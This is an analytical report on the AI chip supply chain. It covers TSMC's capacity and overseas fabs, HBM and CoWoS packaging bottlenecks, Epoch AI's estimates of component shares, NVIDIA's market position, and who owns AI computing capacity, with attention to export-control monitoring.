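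Rapidus, which the Japanese government and a group of large companies founded in 2022, is the furthest behind. It bases its 2 nm process on work by IBM, showed its first working test transistors in July 2025, and plans mass production for 2027. It has never run a fab at high volume, so its yields and costs are unknown.

Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Texas has an even more ambitious schedule. According to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), Musk wants a test chip by June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits considerable uncertainty. TSMC has talked to him about using part of the site but insists on running any fab there itself.

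Wei says that changing foundries takes about five years, from studying the new process to high-volume production. He has an interest in telling investors this, but TSMC's record in Arizona is consistent with his estimate. The company announced its first fab there in May 2020 and began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later. It was using a process it had already developed in Taiwan, while a newcomer would have to develop one as well.

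The current shortage is probably the best chance these rivals have had in years. At a ceremony in Arizona in December 2026, Wei joked that he had no more wafers to share, and Lisa Su, the head of AMD, asked him for more while on the same stage. A customer who can't get wafers from TSMC has a reason to give a weaker foundry the engineers and money it needs to improve.

### TSMC's spending

TSMC is trying to close that opening by spending more. Its capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025. In January it planned to spend $52 to $56 billion in 2026, and in July it raised that range to $60 to $64 billion, which it kept in October. About 70% to 80% goes to advanced processes. Wei named inflation in the cost of tools as one reason for the increase, so part of it pays for higher prices rather than more machines.

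TSMC had spent 40.64 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even the bottom of its spending range, it would have to spend over 19 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with 13.84 billion in the third. It can pay for this from its own operations, which brought in 783 billion Taiwan dollars between April and June, more than the 496 billion it invested.

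A fab built for orders that don't come is costly, so TSMC checks whether its customers are using their chips. Wei says it follows the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, to make sure that chips don't end up in storage. TSMC therefore already collects some information about where its products go, which is relevant to monitoring. But it collects this information to forecast demand, not to catch customers who lie about the destination, and dies it made have reached Huawei through an intermediary.

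### Arizona, Japan and Germany

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from 12 billion dollars in 2020 to 265 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The US government awarded up to 6.6 billion dollars in grants, or 2.5% of the total now planned, for an earlier version with three fabs.

TSMC has both delayed and brought forward the opening dates of its Arizona fabs. It first planned to open the first fab in 2024, postponed it to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers, and then started production in late 2024. It originally promised 3 nm chips from the second fab in 2026, later pushed this back to 2028, and now expects them in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. The third fab should receive its first machines in September 2027, according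 to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC broke ground on the fifth in December 2026.

The table gives the start of volume production at each site, except where it says otherwise.

| Process | Taiwan | Arizona | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | Late 2024 | None |
| 3 nm | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 2028 (planned) |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | Machines from September 2027 (planned) | None announced |
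| A14 | 2028 (planned) | No date | None announced |

Arizona will thus get 3 nm almost five years after Taiwan. The delay for 2 nm should be shorter. If the third fab takes as long as the second to go from its first machines to volume production (about nine months), it will start production around mid-2028, two and a half years after Taiwan.

TSMC's first fab in Japan makes image sensors and other chips on older nodes. TSMC had planned the second for 6 and 7 nm but has switched to 3 nm, which will make Japan another possible source of AI processors. Construction of its German fab, in Dresden, began in 2024, and production should start by the end of 2027. That fab will make chips for cars and industry on nodes too old for AI.

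Making chips abroad costs more, and TSMC expects its overseas fabs to take 2 to 3 percentage points off its gross margin at first and 3 to 4 later. With a gross margin of about 66%, it can easily afford this, so costs alone are unlikely to stop the expansion. Political pressure also favours it. President Trump has pressed Taiwan to make fewer of the world's chips on the island. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants the United States to make 40% and then 50% of the advanced chips it uses, up from less than 2%, but he gave no date.

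Even so, TSMC needs Taiwan for every AI chip it makes. It puts each new node there first because the engineers who develop the process have to work closely with the fab. Of the nearly 20 plants it is developing, 13 are on the island. In December 2026 it still did all its advanced packaging in Asia, and Mint reports that even wafers from Arizona had to go to Taiwan to be made into finished chips. Until TSMC or another company can package large numbers of these chips in the United States, the Arizona fabs offer little protection against losing Taiwan.

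### Taiwan as a single location

TSMC's main fabs stand in a few cities along Taiwan's west coast and share one power grid. On 3 April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, the island's strongest in 25 years, briefly interrupted production. TSMC evacuated some fabs and scrapped some wafers. It reported that more than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, with no damage to its EUV machines. It estimated the loss after insurance at about 3 billion Taiwan dollars (roughly 90 million US dollars) and expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

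That is good evidence that TSMC can recover from a shock when power, transport and suppliers keep working, but little evidence of how it would cope with a blockade, which could cut off all of them for months. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and gas provides nearly half of its electricity. During the Middle East crisis in April 2026, TSMC told investors that the government had secured liquefied natural gas through at least May, about six weeks ahead. TSMC also keeps safety stocks of helium and other gases, but it doesn't publish how long they would last.

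Estimates of the cost of a blockade of Taiwan depend on what they include. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over 2 trillion dollars of economic activity at risk, not counting the effects of sanctions or military escalation. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would reduce world output by 5% in the first year, or about 5 trillion dollars, and that a war would reduce it by twice as much. In its blockade scenario, Taiwan's economy shrinks by 12.2%, China's by 8.9% and America's by 3.3%. Both estimates model an event that has never happened. They also predate most of the AI boom, so they probably understate how much now depends on TSMC.

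China would bear a large share of the loss, which gives it a reason not to risk the fabs, but it might also hope to capture them. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely if China invaded, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials of this. Neither company has publicly shown how this would work. Even without a remote shutdown, captured fabs would probably be of limited use. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and spare parts. A remote shutdown would deny China the machines more quickly, but it would also cut off everyone else's supply of advanced chips.

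## Packaging and memory: the inputs that limit how many AI chips are made

In 2025, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon needed about a tenth of the world's advanced processor wafers for their AI chips, but around nine tenths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. More EUV machines at TSMC would probably not have led to many more AI chips that year, because there would not have been enough memory or packaging for the extra processors.

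### Why a processor needs HBM and CoWoS

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory. Suppose it has to read 200 gigabytes. NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell chip, reads about 8 terabytes a second from its HBM, so this takes 25 milliseconds. At half a terabyte a second, a typical speed for ordinary server memory, it would take 400 milliseconds, and the processor would be idle for most of that time. One reading can serve many users at once, but every user's conversation takes up memory too. A few companies, such as Cerebras, avoid HBM by putting memory on the processor itself, but that memory takes up so much silicon that a large model needs many of their chips.

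HBM is fast because it has far more connections than ordinary memory. Its makers thin a dozen or more dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and stack them on a base die that directs the data. Vertical wires run through the silicon, and microscopic balls of solder join each layer to the next. A stack of twelve is only about 0.75 mm thick, according to DonanımHaber's *Bellek krizi ne zaman ve nasıl sona erecek?*

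A circuit board can't carry as many wires as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs to connect to the processor. In CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), the wires run through an interposer, a thin base under both. A Blackwell package holds two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. If the packaging fails, all of them are usually lost, so a low packaging yield also wastes scarce dies and memory. TSMC claims yields above 98% even on its largest packages, which are 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

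TSMC expects to make packages of more than 14 times that area, with up to 24 memory stacks, by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). A wafer has the area of about fifteen of today's largest packages but fewer than six of the planned ones, and fewer still will fit because rectangular packages leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer. The number of packages will therefore grow more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers, although each package will do more computing.

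### Why only three companies make HBM in volume

A company that wants to make HBM must first make good DRAM, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* says a new memory fab costs 15 to 20 billion dollars and usually takes several years to start up. Memory prices have often collapsed just as new fabs opened. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron bought Elpida the following year.

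Stacking is a separate skill, and the risk of failure grows with each layer. If each layer has a 99% chance of going on correctly, 89% of twelve-layer stacks and 85% of sixteen-layer stacks work. At 97% per layer, those figures fall to 69% and 61%. A newcomer would throw away many good dies while it learned.

It would also need a customer willing to test its product. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia posts 14th straight record quarter a week after Huang's exit* explains that memory makers design and test HBM for a particular AI chip, and that changing suppliers requires new certification and design changes. Even Samsung, the largest memory maker, struggled to pass NVIDIA's tests. Reuters reported in May 2024 that its HBM had failed because of heat and power consumption, and its twelve-layer HBM3E reportedly passed only in September 2025. Chinese memory makers, which Huawei needs for its own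 AI chips, are further behind.

The three companies can't simply switch all their DRAM lines to HBM, because a bit of HBM uses about as much manufacturing capacity as three bits of ordinary memory. A Micron executive says that making more HBM leaves less memory for everyone else (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). AI companies have mostly won the competition for memory, and Micron gave up its Crucial brand of memory for home computers.

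### How Epoch AI counted the parts

No company publishes how many wafers, packages and memory stacks go into AI chips. Epoch AI estimated these quantities for each quarter of 2024 and 2025, mostly from company accounts and analysts' reports. It started with its own estimates of how many chips each designer had sold, based on revenue, prices and the mix of products. Chips are sold weeks or months after their parts are made, so Epoch AI moved the demand for parts back to the quarter in which the designer probably used them.

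Epoch AI then added chips that companies had made but not yet sold. In January 2026 NVIDIA held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost. Epoch AI attributed 70% to 80% of this to GPUs and divided it by an estimated cost per chip, making separate allowances for unfinished chips and for memory bought in advance. These cost estimates could be checked when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for China, and NVIDIA wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip, that is 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave.

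Google and Amazon don't hold finished chips on their balance sheets. Epoch AI extended Amazon's 2025 production trend for one more quarter and estimated Google's production from the revenue forecast of Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs.

The next step turns chips into parts:

processor wafers = chips / (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

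HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

Finally, Epoch AI divided these amounts by world supply. For processors, it calculated supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer and adding other foundries' production. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer comes to about 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. For CoWoS, Epoch AI took analysts' figures for year-end capacity and assumed steady growth in between. It measured HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimates that the whole market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

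A rough calculation for a million B300s shows why the shares differ so much. It assumes that each processor wafer holds enough dies for 30 chips, with a die yield of 70%, and that each CoWoS wafer holds 16 packages, with a packaging yield of 95%. It also assumes that each chip uses 288 gigabytes of HBM at $12 a gigabyte.

| Input | Needed for a million B300s | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
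| Processor wafers, 3 to 5 nm | 50,000 | 3.8 million | 1.3% |
| CoWoS wafers | 66,000 | 640,000 | 10% |
| HBM | $3.6 billion | $35 billion | 10% |

Ten million such chips would have used up the year's packaging and memory, but only 13% of the processor wafers.

### How certain the shares are

Many of the inputs to these formulas are guesses, so Epoch AI gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. It reports the median and the interval that contains the middle 90% of results. In about 5% of the runs for 2025, the four companies used more HBM than the world produced. That is impossible, but it happened rarely enough to suggest that the annual totals are about right. The quarterly figures are less reliable because they depend on when the model assumes that each company used its stock.

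The intervals cover errors in the inputs better than errors in the model itself, such as the assumption that CoWoS capacity grew smoothly. Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. TrendForce put NVIDIA's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI put it at 69%. JP Morgan's estimate of 96,000 CoWoS wafers for Broadcom is higher than Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google's TPUs, possibly because Broadcom has other customers. Not all of these checks are independent, because SemiWiki supplied both some of the model's capacity figures and some of the estimates that Epoch AI compared with its results.

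Epoch AI has published several estimates of these shares. The 12% share of advanced processor wafers comes from a calculation that also put the four companies' share of both CoWoS and HBM at over 90% in 2025. The quarterly model gives 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for processor wafers. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives 80% to 85% for CoWoS and about 11% for processor wafers.

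Most of the difference between the estimates comes from the period covered. The estimate of over 90% compares the chips of 2025 with the supply available when their parts were made, which was partly in 2024, when capacity was smaller. The quarterly model uses the supply of calendar 2025. About 560,000 CoWoS wafers are 87% of the 640,000 available in 2025, but 93% of the roughly 600,000 available in the earlier period. Using the earlier period also raises the processor share from 10% to just over 11%. The estimate of 80% to 85% leaves out the first quarter of 2025, when the four companies used almost all the CoWoS supply.

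The 11% figure for processors is harder to explain, because it is meant to apply to both years, but the quarterly model gives 7.1% for 2024. On either figure, AI chips used a small share of the processor wafers and most of the other two inputs.

### From packaging to memory

The quarterly estimates show how quickly the tightest constraint moved. The table gives the share of world supply that the four companies used.

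| Quarter | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January to March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October to December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging became easier to get because TSMC nearly doubled its monthly CoWoS capacity in 2025. Memory became scarcer because newer chips need more of it. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the B300 has 288. NVIDIA's HBM purchases rose from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion in a year, while the whole HBM market doubled.

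The HBM column somewhat overstates the shortage. In December 2024, just before new US export controls took effect, Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. When Chinese buyers then dropped out, the American companies' share rose automatically, even though more memory was left for them. The figure for late 2025 also includes memory that NVIDIA had bought but not yet used. Still, SK Hynix and Micron had sold all they could make that year, which is better evidence of a shortage than the shares are.

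The last slump made memory makers cautious. DonanımHaber reports that they invested little in new capacity in 2024 and for most of 2025, just as spending on AI data centres took off. A new memory fab takes at least 18 months to build and bring to full production, so the low investment was still limiting supply in 2026.

As demand rose, the four companies' spending on components grew from $22.0 billion in 2024 to $52.1 billion in 2025, not counting servers, networks and buildings. HBM accounted for $12.1 billion (55%) of the 2024 total and $31.5 billion (60%) of the 2025 total, and its share was about two thirds by the end of 2025. In 2025 the companies also spent more on CoWoS ($8.3 billion) than on the processor wafers ($7.0 billion).

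### Three shortages at once in late 2026

Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025. The evidence for 2026 is mostly prices, contracts and company statements, and it suggests that memory is still the input in shortest supply.

SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80%. It has long-term agreements for more than half its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that NVIDIA's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts.

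Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by about two years. SK Hynix says it could last through 2030, while the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, doesn't expect supply and demand to balance before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Both companies sell memory and may benefit from predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one are more likely to sign long contracts. SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the year, which suggests that investors are less sure demand will last. The company has enough money to expand, since it plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026 and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from a one-off investment gain.

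Packaging is tight again too. TSMC is reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, though it hasn't confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts CoWoS capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. The China Times, as relayed by Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026), gives figures of more than 130,000 and 200,000. On either estimate, TSMC plans to expand capacity by at least half in a year. Testing may slow this down, since a Rubin chip could need up to seven times as long on the test machines as a chip from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell.

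Intel offers an alternative, EMIB-T, which connects the dies through small bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. Taiwanese analysts cited in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) expect it to reach the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, less than a tenth of what TSMC plans.

Processor wafers were plentiful for AI companies in 2025 but have become scarce too. Rubin and several rival chips need TSMC's 3 nm process. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027 (The Decoder, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, 2026). TSMC can still move wafers from phones to AI, and a quarter of phone makers' 3 nm wafers would be enough for about 700,000 Rubin GPUs. It is also adding a 3 nm fab in Tainan, but that won't start volume production until the first half of 2028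 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

The tightest input may also differ from one buyer to another. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said in November that demand still exceeded supply, and that she named wafers, substrates and advanced packaging among the critical parts. NVIDIA has already reserved a lot of memory, but a smaller designer without such contracts may have wafers and no HBM.

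### What a cut would do at each step

The number of finished AI chips can't exceed what the scarcest input allows:

chips = the smallest of (processor dies / dies per chip, packages, HBM stacks / stacks per chip)

If the world had lost a fifth of its advanced wafer production in 2025, the remaining wafers would still have been eight times what the four AI designers used. The designers would have had to outbid phone makers, but they could have made about as many chips as before. Losing a fifth of HBM production at the end of that year would have reduced their memory supply by at least 17%. They could have limited the drop in chip production by putting less memory in each chip, with some loss of performance.

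ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is the best-known in the industry. The supply of these machines did not limit the number of AI chips made in 2025, but that could change quickly. If AI takes 86% of 3 nm wafers in 2027, losing a fifth of all 3 nm wafers would cut production of 3 nm AI chips by at least 7%, even if AI chips got all the rest. Memory makers also need EUV machines, and customers have reportedly offered to buy some for SK Hynix.

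Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that the United States requires evidence that exports of NVIDIA's older H200 to China won't reduce the chip capacity available to American customers before it will license them. The H200 doesn't compete with Rubin for 3 nm wafers, but a million H200s need about half as much HBM as a million B300s. The same export could therefore pass the test when wafers limit production and fail it when memory does.

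## NVIDIA: a dominant designer that owns no chip factories

NVIDIA designs about three fifths of the world's new AI computing capacity and manufactures none of it. It is easier to replace than ASML, Zeiss or TSMC, because Google, Amazon and AMD already design chips that leading AI developers use. But these rivals are also American and rely on the same factories as NVIDIA, so buyers who switched to their chips would still depend on TSMC and be subject to US law.

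### Chips, networks and software

NVIDIA sells GPUs individually, on boards of eight and in racks of 72. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the production cost of a B200, an early Blackwell chip, at about $6,400, while Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, announced a price of $30,000 to $40,000. Analysts' estimates for a full rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro buy GPUs and sell them in complete servers. By one 2023 estimate, servers that NVIDIA packaged itself brought in only a fifth of its data-centre revenue.

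A large model runs on many GPUs at once, and they have to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection leaves them idle. NVIDIA also sells the links inside each rack and the switches and cables between racks. From February to October 2025, networking brought in $20.4 billion of NVIDIA's $131.4 billion in data-centre revenue. The company designs and tests all these parts as one system, whereas a buyer who combines parts from several makers has to do much of that testing alone.

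NVIDIA makes most of its money on hardware and gives away its most important software, CUDA, which runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. Software and cloud services earned it about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion for all its computing products.

### Why customers stay

NVIDIA released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for other calculations. Most AI engineers rarely use it directly. They write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls a CUDA library when their program multiplies two large tables of numbers. The library picks a kernel, a small program tuned for that operation on that chip, and the kernel divides the work among thousands of arithmetic units.

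PyTorch also runs on AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so a simple program may need few changes. But leading developers write their own kernels for speed, and they have to rewrite these for a new chip, then check that the model still gives the right answers and find out why some parts run slowly. Their engineers, who have often worked only with CUDA, learn the new chip's faults as they go.

This work costs about the same however many chips a company buys. Suppose it takes 50 engineers one year, at $500,000 each, for a total of $25 million, and the new chip does the same job for 10% less. The company then has to spend $250 million on chips to recover the cost. A start-up may never spend that much. OpenAI, which reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, would recover it in about six days. The largest customers therefore have the most reason to leave NVIDIA, while small ones tend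 to stay.

Academic habits also favour NVIDIA. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) puts NVIDIA's products at about 91% of the chip mentions it tracks in AI papers, based on a full-year projection. When researchers publish code for NVIDIA's chips, they make new methods easiest to try on those chips. The 91% figure is a poor guide to what companies buy, however, because much of their work never appears in a paper.

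AI may be making it easier to switch away from NVIDIA. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge From The Very Companies Driving The AI* describes a JPMorgan analysis in which one AI developer said that getting models running on AMD's GPUs used to take six to twelve months and now takes three days. According to the analysis, this is because newer AI models now do the engineering work. This is a single account, and getting a model to run is easier than getting it to run fast on thousands of chips. But if other developers have the same experience, CUDA will protect NVIDIA much less than it used to.

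### Supply reserved years ahead

A customer who is willing to rewrite its software still has to find a rival with chips to sell. NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers, $390 billion by October 2026, had more than tripled since April. Tom's Hardware lists when they fall due:

| NVIDIA's fiscal year | Commitments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to late January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
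| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

The $203 billion for fiscal 2028 is nearly four times what NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent on processor wafers, packaging and HBM in 2025, although NVIDIA's commitments also cover other parts. The commitments include agreements with packaging and testing firms and with makers of substrates, the small boards under each package. NVIDIA may also pay suppliers in advance so that they can expand sooner. A smaller designer can't easily match such offers.

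NVIDIA also uses its money to keep customers. It has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. According to JPMorgan, it spent 58% of its operating cash flow over three quarters on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. This helps AI companies buy more chips than they could otherwise afford, but it exposes NVIDIA to losses if they can't pay.

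### Why NVIDIA's share can be 63% or 90%

Longterm Wiki puts NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 90%, while Epoch AI's figures put it at just over 60%. Most of the gap comes from the chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres, which Epoch AI includes. The higher figures usually cover only "merchant" chips, which a designer sells to other companies.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents:

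H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip / same figure for an H100)

Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of those TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure compares chips on paper and ignores memory, networking and software, which can make one chip much more useful than another with the same rating.

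NVIDIA shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. NVIDIA's share was 65.5% of the total, 89% excluding Google and Amazon, and 93% excluding Huawei as well. The last figure is close to the 95% that Peddie's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* gives for the market leader.

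| What the figure counts | Period | NVIDIA's share |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of all AI chips shipped | October to December 2025 | 65.5% |
| Capacity of all AI chips shipped | April to June 2026 | 62.5% |
| The same, without Google's and Amazon's chips | October to December 2025 | 89% |
| Power capacity in AI developers' announced deals | 2026 onwards | 28% |

The 62.5% is Epoch AI's estimate, reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026), which puts Google at 25.4%. A fall of three percentage points in half a year is small compared with the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Some of the errors probably repeat from quarter to quarter, though, and so affect the trend less.

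NVIDIA's share probably fell further in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If everyone else's shipments grew by 21%, as NVIDIA's data-centre revenue did in its nearest fiscal quarter, NVIDIA's share would have been about 54%. But NVIDIA's new Rubin chips offer more computing per dollar, so the computing capacity it shipped probably grew faster than its revenue. If that capacity grew by 50%, NVIDIA's share would have been about 59%.

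JPMorgan's figure of 28% for NVIDIA covers future projects, which can shrink or fail after they are announced. An earlier version of the analysis gave NVIDIA 39%, compared with more than 80% for 2023 to 2025. In the revised version, described in Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026), custom chips developed with Broadcom have 23%, AMD 18%, Amazon's Trainium 16% and Google's TPUs 14%. These are shares of electrical power, and a gigawatt of one chip can do much more computing than a gigawatt of another.

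The distinction between merchant and in-house chips is also becoming less useful, because Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers. Counting all of Google's shipments at the end of 2025 as merchant chips would lower NVIDIA's share of the merchant market from 89% to 69%.

### How good the substitutes are

TPUs are the most complete substitute so far. Google uses them to train and run its Gemini models. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs, choosing among them by task. A developer with enough engineers to support several kinds of chip can therefore build leading models without depending on NVIDIA alone.

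Amazon's Trainium has one very large user, Anthropic. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But this is little evidence of how well Trainium would suit a customer without ready access to Amazon's engineers. Epoch AI is also less sure of its Trainium totals than of its figures for any other designer.

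AMD sells to anyone, as NVIDIA does, but had only about 5% of shipped capacity at the end of 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations, with the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026. JPMorgan cites a comparison that ranked AMD ahead of NVIDIA at inference (running trained models) once memory and communication between chips were included. It also cites tests of a large Chinese model in which TPUs compared well with NVIDIA's GB300 at most speeds. Competing is easier in inference than in training, because many copies of a model can run separately, while a training run has to keep far more chips working together.

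All these rivals need TSMC. Google, for example, buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC. TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs also need HBM and advanced packaging. Cerebras's chips, also made by TSMC, don't use HBM, but they account for only 2% of the power in JPMorgan's list. While memory or packaging is in short supply, an extra TPU mostly means one fewer chip for someone else. Competition among designers can lower prices and improve chips, but it does little to increase the number of chips the factories can make.

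If NVIDIA stopped selling chips, its rivals would have to roughly triple their late-2025 shipments to replace the lost capacity. Google doubled its shipments in one quarter, which suggests that rivals could expand quickly once they have parts on order. But they would first have to take over NVIDIA's wafers and packaging, and memory makers would have to adapt HBM made for NVIDIA's chips. It seems plausible that the largest buyers could replace NVIDIA's chips in a year or two. Smaller buyers would also need time to move off CUDA. Establishing a new maker of EUV machines would probably still take much longer.

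### What NVIDIA can do for denial and monitoring

The United States can stop NVIDIA's exports without another government's help. It can also restrict the main alternatives, since Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom are American. NVIDIA and three other American designers accounted for 97% of the capacity shipped in late 2025, by Voronoi's figures. The main exception is Huawei, which overtook NVIDIA in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance. Banning exports of NVIDIA's chips can't stop Huawei from designing its own, so Huawei's access to a factory that can make them matters more.

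For monitoring, the same 97% means that four companies' sales records could cover nearly all new AI chips outside Huawei's supply. Start-ups and the small in-house programmes at Microsoft and Meta would need separate records. NVIDIA knows who buys from it, but the first buyer is often a server maker, which resells the machine. Billing addresses can also be misleading about where chips go. The share of NVIDIA's revenue billed to Singapore rose from 8% to 22% after US export controls began, and NVIDIA has said it ships most of those products elsewhere.

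NVIDIA may also know a buyer's name but too little about the buyer. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports linked him to a former Megaspeed executive, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. US intelligence services had reportedly concluded that she passed information to Beijing, which denies it. NVIDIA's board reinstated Huang eleven days later, after hearing from senior US officials. President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026).

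NVIDIA's board kept its internal investigation open and created a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, as Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026) reports. The committee may improve NVIDIA's records, but other countries may hesitate to trust them because the board consults the US government about the company's chief executive.

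### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) with others from the same data, as reported by longform.social.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Main chips |
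|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | TPUs |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | NVIDIA |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% | NVIDIA, Trainium |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% | NVIDIA, AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | NVIDIA |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 million | just over 5% | Huawei, NVIDIA |

Inspectors with access to these five companies' data centres could therefore account for most of the world's known AI chips. Large sites are also hard to hide. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public tracker, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, even though Epoch AI has no power to demand records.

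The remaining 29% would take more work per chip because it includes many smaller owners, whose purchases are growing quickly. NVIDIA's sales to the largest cloud companies rose by 71% in the year to October 2026, while its sales to all other data-centre customers nearly tripled. The large companies' share of its data-centre revenue therefore fell from about 69% to 56%. Google's and Amazon's own chips partly offset this shift, but a list of owners that was nearly complete in 2025 could soon have large gaps.

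Epoch AI's estimate for China excludes smuggled chips and the capacity Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Epoch AI considers smuggling too small to bring China close to the American cloud companies. An agreement would still have to deal with smuggled chips, since their owners have the strongest reason not to declare them.

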